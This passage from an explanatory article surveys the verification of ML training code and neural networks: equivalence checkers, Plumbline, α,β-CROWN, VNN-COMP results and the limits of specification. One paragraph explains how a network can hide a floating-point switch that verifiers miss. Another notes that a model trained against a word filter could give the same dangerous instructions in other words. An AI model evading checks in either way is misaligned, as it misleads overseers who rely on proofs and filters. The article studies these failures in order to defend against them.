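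Verifying a whole model at once would need too much memory, so Scalify verifies it one layer at a time. The layers of a large language model have nearly the same structure, so the tool reuses one layer's result for others that match it. On a six-core computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, it verified the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3.1 in 48 seconds and the 405-billion-weight version in 2 minutes 37 seconds. The time grew with the number of layers, but not with the size of the matrices or the number of devices.

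Scalify found five previously unknown bugs in two Amazon frameworks. It also detected and located 17 of 19 known bugs that Zulkifli and colleagues had reproduced from earlier studies.

Scalify comes closer to a routine check than most of the proofs described so far. It takes minutes and needs no handwritten specification, and nobody has to repair old proofs because the tool constructs a new one each time. Specialists still have to write the rules. The basic set took about 6,500 lines of code, but supporting another way of splitting a model took only 30 more. If engineers invent a method that the rules don't cover, Scalify may fail to verify a correct program. Its makers accept such false alarms in exchange for soundness, which depends on every rule being correct.

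Scalify reports tests only on *inference*, which means calculating a trained model's answers, and attributes this limit to the framework used, not the method. Still, a proof about inference doesn't cover the gradients or the weight updates, where the DeepSeek error occurred. Developers may compare the gradients numerically as an extra check.

A successful proof does not rule out all software bugs as the cause of a badly performing model, although Zulkifli and colleagues write that it does. The proof covers the graph, but not the program that prepares the training data or whatever turns the graph into machine instructions. The one-device version may also be wrong. Entangle (2026), which proves that a many-device model refines its one-device original, also depends on the original being correct. Wen and colleagues point out that when a framework first supports a new model, all versions of the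 model share the new code. A mistake in that code appears on both sides of the comparison, so the two still match. Intel had the same problem when a chip design and its specification both reused outdated material.

### Comparing code from different teams

Two teams that program the same model separately are less likely to make the same mistake. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Hu and Xia, 2026) compares versions from two widely used libraries: Transformers, which many people treat as the reference, and vLLM, which runs models faster. The paper's tool, Emerge, also uses an e-graph. But the libraries divide the work into different operations, and writing rules for all the differences by hand would take too long.

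Emerge finds most of the rules itself. It runs both programs on the same input and finds places where their values nearly match. From each match it forms a candidate general rule, tests or proves it, and applies it wherever it fits. For example, the libraries use different commands to cut a matrix into three parts. One command makes pieces of width 512, and the other makes three pieces of about equal width. The two commands give the same result for a matrix of width 1,536. For a width of 1,000, the first gives pieces of 512 and 488, while the second gives 334, 334 and 332. Emerge therefore adds the condition that the width is 3 × 512, and an SMT solver proves the rule under that condition.

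Emerge has no proof for other rules. vLLM calculates *attention*, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, in a single block of code that the solver can't analyse. Emerge checks the rule for this block with a property-based test, which runs it on random inputs and accepts it if the results agree. A verdict of "equivalent" can therefore depend on both proved and tested steps. Zhan and colleagues provide the list of rules with the evidence for each, so readers can see how much of the argument depends on tests.

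Emerge detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found 8 new problems, which the libraries' developers confirmed. Because it missed three bugs and its rules are only tested, passing its check is weaker evidence than a proof, but it can check code that Scalify's handwritten rules don't cover. Like Scalify's tests, this work covers only inference.

### Matching a recorded run

A team can also run the new program and the trusted one on the same data and require identical results. In *ForgeTrain*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used this method to control AI agents that wrote complete training programs, each for one model and one type of hardware. These programs were meant to run faster than general-purpose frameworks, which carry code for many models and chips that a particular team doesn't use.

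The trusted framework trains the model while the system records its intermediate values, gradients and weight updates. The records include rare events, such as the first step after a restart. The agents' program then has to reproduce every recorded number to the last bit. The agents can't alter these numbers or the tests.

Because the match must be exact, a bug that changes the values even slightly makes the program fail. Two errors that cancel out in the final loss would still show up in the intermediate values. Passing shows only that the program matches the trusted framework on the recorded cases, although He and colleagues say that such a program is "provably" computing the framework's result. The program could behave differently on a longer text or a different number of devices, and it will also reproduce any mistake in the trusted framework.

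Exact matching also rules out most ways of making a program faster, because adding numbers in a different order changes the last digits. One program that matched every recorded number ran at only about 80% of the speed of Megatron-LM, the trusted framework in that case. He and colleagues therefore relaxed the requirement in a second stage. The agents could rearrange the calculation as long as the loss stayed close to the trusted framework's, with further checks on the gradients and on the trained models' performance. In seven combinations of model and hardware, the resulting programs made 4.7% to 33.2% better use of the chips than the trusted frameworks.

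The looser checks leave some doubt. In one comparison, two billion-weight models reached almost the same final loss, 1.3227 and 1.3226. The model from the agents' program then scored 4.7 points lower on one reasoning test and 3.5 points higher on one programming test, and its average over eight tests was 0.7 points lower. These differences could easily be chance, since two runs of the same training program can also produce models of different quality, but one run of each program is not enough to distinguish chance from a small fault.

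An equivalence proof would suit this second stage well. Reordering a sum of real numbers doesn't change its value, so a proof could allow the rearrangements that an exact comparison rejects and still catch a missing addition. The proof would not cover rounding, though, and the agents also wrote the kind of specialised GPU code that Emerge can only test.

### Checking each part of a training run

Plumbline, a system Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, divides a training run into parts and compares each with a reference that the code under test did not produce. Where only one answer is right, the match must be exact. For instance, Plumbline saves a run, reloads it and compares every number. Before loading weights, it fills the model with NaNs, so any weight the loading code skips is easy to see.

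Gradients need a tolerance. Plumbline runs one training step with the framework and the same step with the model's original published code, at higher precision. For each group of weights it computes

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here g is the framework's gradient, g_ref is the reference gradient, and the bars stand for the length of a vector. If a whole group's gradient came out eight times too large, s would be 7. Plumbline measures how much s varies between repeated runs and how much it changes with lower precision, then reports a failure if s is more than four times the larger of these two values.

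In the cases that Wen and colleagues examined, steps without a known fault stayed below 3.44 times the larger value, and steps that failed because of a known fault reached at least 4.35 times that value. The limit of 4 separated the two groups only narrowly, so a slightly smaller fault would pass the check.

In September and October 2026, Plumbline found 61 problems across five models and three frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that had passed the system's checks for stable training. The table groups the silent problems by what went wrong and gives the main reference for each kind.

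| What went wrong | Silent problems | What Plumbline compares with |
|---|---|---|
| The training text, or the choice of which words to learn from, differed from the model's official format | 11 | The official format |
| A layer failed when the framework split it, packed several documents together or used different GPU code | 6 | The model's original code |
| Converting the file of weights changed the model | 5 | The original file |
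| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | The saved state |
| Weight updates were lost or wrong | 4 | A recalculation at high precision |
| The failure depended on the length of the text | 1 | The published training recipe |

Equivalence checkers such as Scalify deal mainly with the second kind, which accounts for 6 of the 32. One team's two-month count can't establish how common each kind is, and Plumbline detects only the errors its checks cover. But if the proportions are roughly typical, even a perfect proof that the many-device model equals the one-device model would miss most silent errors. Several of the other errors also involve behavior that is simple to specify. For example, loading a saved run should restore exactly the state that was saved, and engineers could prove that a program does this as they would for other ordinary software.

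Plumbline checks only the cases it runs. The gradient test covers one step, the first few layers and the settings the team tries. Plumbline also needs a trustworthy reference. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came out, the usual reference library had no version of it, so Plumbline returned no result for that model's layers. Scalify's proof covers every input but applies to a much smaller part of the system.

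Of the 61 problems, 27 were in libraries that the frameworks depend on, so a team that had proved all of its own code correct would still have encountered them. The maintainers of a shared library are best placed to run an equivalence check for those errors, because they could do it once for everyone who uses the library.

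## What can be proved about a trained neural network?

Correct training code doesn't guarantee a correct network, so a tool called a verifier examines the trained network itself. It tries to prove a statement of this form:

for every input x in a set D, the network's output f(x) lies in a set P

An engineer chooses both sets. For example, ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that output turning advice to help aircraft avoid collisions. A specification could require that when another aircraft is close and straight ahead (D), the network never outputs "continue on course" (P).

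The best-known property is *local robustness*, which means a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a set distance of a given one. An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the highest. For a photograph of a cat, D might contain every version in which no brightness value differs from the original by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The verifier must prove that "cat" keeps the highest score for all of them. Testing them all is impossible, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and with five options for each, D contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ images.

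### A network small enough to verify by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 + h2

The function max(0, z) is called a *ReLU*. When z is positive, a neuron that uses this function is active and outputs z. Otherwise, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

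*Bound propagation* computes upper and lower limits on the network's values, layer by layer. Its simplest form uses intervals. Since both inputs lie between 0 and 1, x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same limits hold for x1 + x2 − 1 and h2. Adding the upper limits for h1 and h2 gives y ≤ 2, which isn't enough.

However, y cannot reach 2, because h1 can reach 1 only when x2 = 0 and h2 only when x2 = 1. Interval bounds don't account for both neurons depending on the same x2, so the verifier can only return "unknown".

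*Branch and bound* divides the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough. Here the verifier can split on whether each neuron is active:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | y equals | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| inactive | active | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| active | active | 2·x1 − 1 | 1 |

In every case y ≤ 1, which proves the property. Within each case the network is a sum of its inputs, so the verifier can cancel terms that interval bounds treat separately.

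### Why the number of cases explodes

Two undecided neurons gave four cases, and n undecided neurons can give 2ⁿ. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. In practice, bound propagation shows that many neurons are always active or always inactive for the inputs in D, so they don't need to be split.

No known method avoids the explosion for every network. ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. For example, if x1 and x2 can only be 0 (false) or 1 (true), then h2 is 1 exactly when both are true, and h1 is 1 exactly when x1 is true and x2 is false. SAT ReLU, a set of test problems for verifiers, turns random formulas into networks so that a violation exists exactly when some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly determine whether such formulas can be made true, which nobody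 knows how to do. Katz and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which puts it in the same class of hard problems.

### How α,β-CROWN tightens the bounds

The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces intervals with straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2. For the small network, this gives

h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2
h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2
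y ≤ x1 + 1/2 ≤ 1.5

The x2 terms cancel, and the verifier proves the property without splitting. Proving y ≤ 1.2 takes three cases instead of four. If neuron 1 is inactive, y equals h2, which is at most (x1 + x2)/2 and so at most 1. The verifier therefore has to split on neuron 2 only when neuron 1 is active. In a large network, proving the property on one branch without splitting it further can remove millions of cases.

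The α in the tool's name refers to the lines below each neuron. Any line α·z with α between 0 and 1 stays below max(0, z), but some choices work better than others. Suppose the verifier has to show that h1 − (x1 − x2)/2 is never negative. Replacing h1 with α(x1 − x2) gives

(α − 1/2)(x1 − x2)

With α = 0 or α = 1 this can fall to −0.5, so the proof fails. With α = 1/2 it is always 0, and the proof succeeds. α,β-CROWN improves α for each neuron in small steps, much as training improves weights.

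β lets the verifier use what it knows about the current case. When neuron 1 is inactive, x1 ≤ x2. Suppose the verifier needs an upper bound on x1 − x2/2. Looking only at the ranges of the inputs, it gets 1, from x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, but this point doesn't belong to the case. Since x2 − x1 is never negative here, adding β(x2 − x1) can only raise the expression, so a limit on the new expression is also a limit on the old one. With β = 1/2 the sum is x1/2, and the bound drops from 1 to 0.5.

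All these calculations are simple arithmetic that a GPU can do for many cases at once. For some smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also passes the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

### What the tools solve in competition

Toolmakers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 at the VNN-COMP competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on seven tools. Each problem in a benchmark consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The time limits within each benchmark could total at most six hours, and the organisers ran the tools on rented Amazon machines of equal cost.

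α,β-CROWN came first. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95%. NeuralSAT solved 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092. The average hides large differences between benchmarks, including some outside the main track:

| Benchmark | Weights in each network | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
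| ViT (images, small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |
| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | at most 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The ACAS Xu result shows how much verification tools have improved. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days to check, and the checks on others never finished.

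The 95% falls to 92% without safeNLP, whose tiny networks supplied 40% of the main track's problems. But the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks leave out images that a basic method could verify at once, which makes the tools look weaker than they would on ordinary images. The α,β-CROWN team proposed all three, and participants vote on which benchmarks enter the main track, so the benchmarks are not a neutral sample of what users need.

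The 2026 edition had 13 tools and a larger main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). This percentage isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, because several benchmarks had moved into the main track.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 1,182 problems by finding counterexamples, so the tools are useful for finding faults as well as ruling them out. In 2025, it found violations of 647 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties, even though the networks had been trained to resist such failures.

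### How far this is from a language model

VGG16, the largest network in the competition, has 138 million weights. Kimi K2, a language model whose weights are public, has about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems are easier than the network's size suggests because they allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons almost fixed. The type of network also matters. Language models are transformers, which multiply values computed from the input by one another, and these products are harder to bound than ReLUs. The ViT benchmark's transformers have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 weights, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Their designers also replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. Even so, the best tool failed on more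 than a third of the problems in 2025.

Some researchers verify a small network attached to a language model instead. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A classifier with 4,000 weights then decides, for instance, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. safeNLP generates different wordings of a sentence, computes the numbers for each, and draws the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover wordings whose numbers fall outside the box, or the language model that computed the numbers.

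### When the verifier is wrong

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. The 2025 competition included SoundnessBench, a set of 50 false properties with hard-to-find counterexamples. CORA wrongly verified 18 of them, and NeuralSAT 12. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark too, and its tool found all 50 counterexamples. In the 2026 main track, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The newcomer Agate had 955, because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples.

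The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no incorrect results in the main track. This is good evidence that AI has made verifiers much easier to build, but it doesn't establish that Vibecheck is sound, because the verifier could still be wrong on other problems. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a proof with every claim that a property holds. Users would then have to trust only a small proof checker rather than the whole verifier.

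A verifier without bugs can still be wrong about the network that a company actually runs. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show that someone can exploit this difference. In exact arithmetic,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 1

The exact value of (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1, but a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers gets 0, because it has too few digits to store 2²⁴ + 1. An attacker could build a sum like this into a network so that it behaves harmlessly when the result is 1 and harmfully when it is 0. A verifier that correctly bounds the exact value would examine only the harmless behaviour. Szász and colleagues built networks that react to the precision or the order of the arithmetic, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

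Carefully rounded interval bounds are reliable if the verifier knows the order in which the computer adds the numbers. But that order isn't fixed on a GPU, and there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs. A team is unlikely to accidentally create a switch that changes its network's behavior depending on the order of addition. A stranger could add one deliberately, though, so a team that downloads a stranger's network can't rely on a proof that ignores the hardware.

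Small rounding errors also cause problems when there is no attacker. In 2025 the competition's organisers found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. They counted 62 incorrect results across all tools when they required an exact violation, and 495 when they allowed an error of one millionth. For 2026, they specified the software used to check counterexamples and required every input to lie exactly within D. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it no longer counts as evidence that another tool is wrong. These rules make the scoring fairer, but the exact network and the deployed one can still differ.

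One way to close that gap is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. The function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of a ReLU, should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. General-purpose software verifiers can detect this kind of error, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) found in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that they perform poorly on whole networks. On 912 examples with up to 170,000 weights, eight such tools gave correct verdicts on an average of 11% and incorrect ones on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

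Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a more promising alternative. It stores every value with the same number of digits after the point, so a verifier can bound the rounding error. Many companies already convert networks to such formats to save memory and power.

### Would it work as a daily check?

Verification already works well for some small networks. Three networks that Collins Aerospace contributed to the competition estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 weights each. One kind of property requires the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are within given limits. In 2025 six of the seven tools solved all 62 problems. A team with a network like this could run the verifier before each release, or even after each change.

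Image classifiers are much harder to verify within a working day. Checking 100 images with a limit of 100 seconds each takes up to 2.8 hours on one machine, or about eight minutes on twenty. The result covers only small changes to those 100 images. For a fuller check, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. Those timeouts alone used 832 hours of computing, or nearly five weeks on one machine.

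Users also need some expertise. Developers can tune their tools' settings for each benchmark, although NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Kaulen entered SuperSimple to find out what a non-expert could expect. This short program searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation without splitting. In 2026 it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems, or 46%, with 14 incorrect results.

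Licences are another obstacle. In 2025 the top two tools used Gurobi, PyRAT was closed-source, and the next two needed MATLAB, a commercial mathematics program. In 2026 n2v joined the competition and solved half of the problems. It is a fully open-source successor to one of the MATLAB tools and works directly with PyTorch.

Even a team that manages all this has to repeat the work each time it retrains the network. *Incremental verification* reduces the cost by reusing the structure of the old proof. Suppose retraining changes the output of the small network to

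y = 1.1·h1 + 0.9·h2

The old proof of y ≤ 1.2 needed three cases. To find them, the verifier computed five bounds: one for the whole problem, two after the first split and two after the second. Now it can go straight to the three final cases and compute only three bounds. These show that y is at most 0.9, 1.1 and 1.1, so the property still holds.

Skipping the intermediate steps can save at most about half the work, since a proof with k final cases has k − 1 intermediate ones. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool, IVAN, that saves more by also dropping splits that did little to tighten the bounds the first time. Compared with verifying the updated network from scratch, IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. At that average speedup, a check that took a day on an image classifier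 would still take ten hours. These savings apply to modest updates, such as storing the weights with fewer digits. A network retrained from a new random start may have little in common with the old one, in which case the old cases don't help.

### A common language for properties

JUnit spread partly because other tools could easily build on it. Verifiers also need to be easy to build on, and VNN-LIB, a file format for properties, is the main attempt to make them so. Engineers use it alongside ONNX, a common file format for networks. To check that the small network satisfies y ≤ 1.5, an engineer writes a VNN-LIB file with the conditions that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and that y is greater than 1.5. The verifier searches for values that meet all the conditions. If there are none, the property holds.

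The first version of VNN-LIB was so loosely defined that every toolmaker wrote a separate program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different files. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the format an exact grammar and a mathematical meaning, which they checked with a proof assistant. A file must also state which kind of number the network uses, so users can now specify whether they want a proof about 32-bit arithmetic or about real numbers. A verifier may still handle rounding incorrectly.

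Version 2.0 can also describe more useful properties. The old format allowed only one network, so comparing two meant merging them into a single file that differed from the deployed files. The new format can refer to two networks at once, for example to require that a compressed network's outputs always stay close to the original's. It can also refer to two runs of the same network, for example to require that raising an input never lowers the output.

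A shared format lets toolmakers build one program for writing specifications that works with many verifiers. Roy and colleagues compare it with SMT-LIB, the common language that helps many tools build on SMT solvers. A machine learning team could likewise write a property once and switch to a better verifier later. By 2026 every benchmark in the competition's main track had a version in the new format, and the tools could read most of them. But ONNX still has no exact definition of what its operations compute. A working group has been preparing one for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

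### Training networks to be easier to verify

A team can train a network to be easier to verify. Ordinary training reduces the error on each example. *Certified training* also uses bound propagation to compute an upper limit on the error over all allowed changes to the example, and adjusts the weights to reduce this limit. The resulting network's bounds stay tight from layer to layer, so a verifier needs fewer splits.

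The cost is accuracy. Kaulen's six networks, which Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art for certified training, had these results:

| Images and largest allowed change | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved correct for all allowed changes | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
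| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and ordinary networks classify more than 95% of them correctly. Protecting a network against changes of 2/255 lowers that accuracy by at least ten percentage points, and protecting it against changes of 8/255 lowers it by nearly forty. Few companies would accept such a loss for a product whose users mostly supply ordinary images.

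The first two rows also show how a slow verifier can affect the choice of network. The verifier proved 60.3% of images safe for the wide network and 66.0% for the standard one. If every image on which it ran out of time is also safe, the totals are 74.6% for the wide network and 72.6% for the standard one. The wide network could therefore be both more accurate and more robust, but a team that needs proofs would have to choose the standard one.

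### Statistical guarantees

Estimating how often a network fails takes less computation than proving that it never does, but it doesn't give certainty. Suppose a team draws 999 altered versions of an image at random and records how far the score of the correct label falls each time. If it draws one more version in the same way, the chance that the score falls further than in all 999 earlier cases is at most 1 in 1,000. *Conformal prediction* uses this idea, and the verifiers NNV and n2v offer it for problems too large for their other methods. It only requires running the network, so it also works for a language model.

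The guarantee covers only versions drawn at random in that way. An attacker searches for the rare version that fails, which the sample may have missed. In the 2025 competition, NNV reported that 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties held and found no counterexamples, probably because it used its statistical method there. When the organisers required exact violations, none of these answers counted as wrong and NNV came first on the benchmark. When they allowed an error of one millionth, other tools' counterexamples contradicted 19 of its answers and NNV came last. SobolBox, which also relies on sampling, had 437 incorrect results under the looser rule and 55 under the stricter one.

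Statistical guarantees are more useful against disturbances that nobody chooses, such as noise in a camera's sensor. The team then has to make sure its random samples resemble the noise the camera will produce.

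## Can the behaviour wanted from a learned model be written down?

A network verifier needs a set of inputs D and a set of acceptable outputs P, and somebody has to choose both. The main argument against verifying trained models is that for most of them nobody can:

1. To verify a behaviour, someone must first specify it.
2. People train models for tasks they cannot specify.
3. Therefore nobody can verify the behaviour that matters most.

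The first premise is true by definition, although a specification can be partial, like the first theorem about clamp.

The second premise is true of many tasks, such as recognising a cat in a photograph, but not all. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional view that people use machine learning when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general algorithm. Such a task can still have a specification. Nobody knows a fast method that always finds a workable school timetable, but the main requirement, that no teacher or room has two classes at once, is short. A few lines of code can check whether a timetable proposed by a model meets it.

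Even where the second premise holds, the conclusion is too strong. It is easy to specify that a car never exceeds 130 km/h, even though nobody can fully specify good driving. The value of verification therefore depends on how many of the important requirements can be specified as precisely as a speed limit.

### An aircraft system with a written specification

The best counterexample to the second premise is ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reluplex* that its developers already knew what the system should do, because they had a table giving the advice for each situation. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern on certified aircraft hardware, and the developers wanted to save memory by replacing it with networks that need less than 3 megabytes.

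Each network receives five numbers: the distance ρ to the other aircraft, the angle θ to it, the angle ψ between the two headings, and the speeds v_own and v_int of the two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

One property requires that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network doesn't advise "clear of conflict". In symbols, for all inputs with

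1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06
ψ ≥ 3.10
v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

the network must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > lowest of the other four scores

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, so "straight ahead" means within about 3.4 degrees. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks it applied to, in just under eight hours of computing. The other three networks cover cases where the aircraft have at least a minute before they come close in height, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice.

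This property is narrow. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so at 1,800 feet they are less than a second apart. The property requires nothing at 2,000 feet, and any turn satisfies it, even one in the wrong direction. Other properties cover some other situations. Katz and colleagues did not prove that an aircraft following the advice avoids a collision. They suggested combining their method with an earlier analysis of when collisions cannot occur.

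The verifier also found a fault in a network and one in a specification. One network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or a weak left turn in certain situations, but the verifier found an input where it did neither. Simulations had already shown this disagreement with the table, and the plan was to retrain the network. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks, but the property was stricter than necessary. The failures were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

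According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software wrote these properties. They had only a few inputs, each with a physical meaning, and a table to compare against. Khlaaf and Ryan argue that such verification suits only well-specified systems, which a team could also have programmed traditionally. ACAS Xu fits that description. It shows that some trained networks have specifications, but it's weak evidence about tasks for which no table exists.

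### What local robustness leaves out

Researchers who verify image classifiers mostly prove local robustness, partly because it doesn't require a definition of a cat. It requires only that the network's label for an image stay the same when no pixel changes by more than some amount δ. A network that labels every image "cat" is therefore robust. Published results usually avoid this problem by counting only images that the network also labels correctly. The correct labels for those images come from people, and the specification covers only images within δ of them.

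Only a network that gives every image the same label could be robust at every possible image. A photograph of a cat can be changed into one of a lorry in steps no larger than δ. If no step may change the label, the network must label the lorry a cat too, and the same argument applies to any two images. Katz and colleagues avoid this by defining *global robustness* in terms of the network's scores, each of which may change by up to a chosen amount ε when the input changes by up to δ. They could prove this property only for small networks.

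Someone also has to choose δ. In tests on one ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found that the advice near one point stayed the same for δ = 0.025 but not for δ = 0.05. They expected engineers would have to set acceptable limits separately for different inputs. For photographs, a limit on each pixel poorly matches what people consider a small change. If a camera moves so that a black cat against a white wall shifts by one pixel, the values along the cat's edge change from 0 to 255 or from 255 to 0. The new photograph looks the same to a person but lies far outside a limit of 2.

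Cordeiro and colleagues trace this problem to the lack of a precise definition of the inputs a network will receive in use. Engineers approximate that set with small regions around the images they already have. Khlaaf and Ryan likewise object that nobody can list all future inputs, and find it unclear what assurance such a proof provides. Their objection is fair if the claim is that a classifier recognises cats, but less persuasive if the worry is an attacker who makes tiny changes to known images, since the property describes that threat directly.

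### From pedestrians to pixels

The rule "stop for pedestrians" is about people and roads, but a network receives only numbers, three million per image from a colour camera with a million pixels. To verify the rule directly, an engineer would have to write a formula that picks out exactly the images that show a pedestrian in the car's path. That formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so the engineer would not need to train one.

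Cordeiro and colleagues describe a more general difficulty, which they call the *embedding gap*. They write a program that contains a network as

s(u ∘ f ∘ e)

Here e converts the objects the program deals with into numbers, f is the network, u converts the network's output back into something meaningful, and s is the ordinary program around them. To prove a property of the whole program, engineers prove a property of f, show that it implies a property of u ∘ f ∘ e, and then show that the second property implies what the users want.

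Even a simple e can cause problems for a verifier. Suppose an input can be only Yes or No, which e converts to 1 and 0. Treating every such value as a separate case quickly takes a lot of computation, so engineers usually have the verifier check all numbers from 0 to 1. It may then report a failure at 0.97, which doesn't correspond to any real input. The specification language Vehicle lets engineers include e and u in the specification and translates the result into queries for a verifier.

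That helps when e is a known formula, such as one that rescales a distance in feet. For "stop for pedestrians", e would have to describe how every pedestrian on the street, in any clothes and weather, turns into pixels.

Language models have the same problem with *tokens*, the short pieces of text they read and write. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025) note that properties are harder to identify and formalise for generative models than for classifiers. Even robustness needs a new definition, because two good answers to the same question can use different words.

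*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, including what the user does with the advice. A team could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

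A simpler substitute may fail once a system optimises for it. A rule against certain words would block some dangerous instructions, but a model trained to satisfy the rule could learn to give the same instructions in other words. Developers could instead train a second network to detect harm and use its output as the specification. A proof would then show that the chatbot satisfies the second network, but there would still be no specification of what that network should count as harmful.

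One way to make specification easier is to state the requirement for the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues credit this approach to Seshia and colleagues, who set it out in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*. A requirement for a car can refer to positions and speeds without defining what a pedestrian looks like. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), takes half a second to react, and then slows by 7 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

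14 × 0.5 + 14² / (2 × 7) = 7 + 14 = 21 metres

Engineers can therefore prove that the car stops in time for a pedestrian standing in the road, provided the detector reports the person from more than 21 metres away. The proof covers the braking but leaves the hard part, the detector's performance, as an assumption that the team can test but still can't prove.

### Verifying against a model of the world

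Dalrymple and colleagues propose to build such assumptions into the proof. Their approach, *guaranteed safe AI*, has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right

For the car, the world model would include the brakes, the road, the detector's error rate and the ways pedestrians can move. The specification could be that the car never hits anyone, or that the probability of it hitting someone stays below a set limit. A strong verifier would supply a proof, but a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure would also satisfy the proposal.

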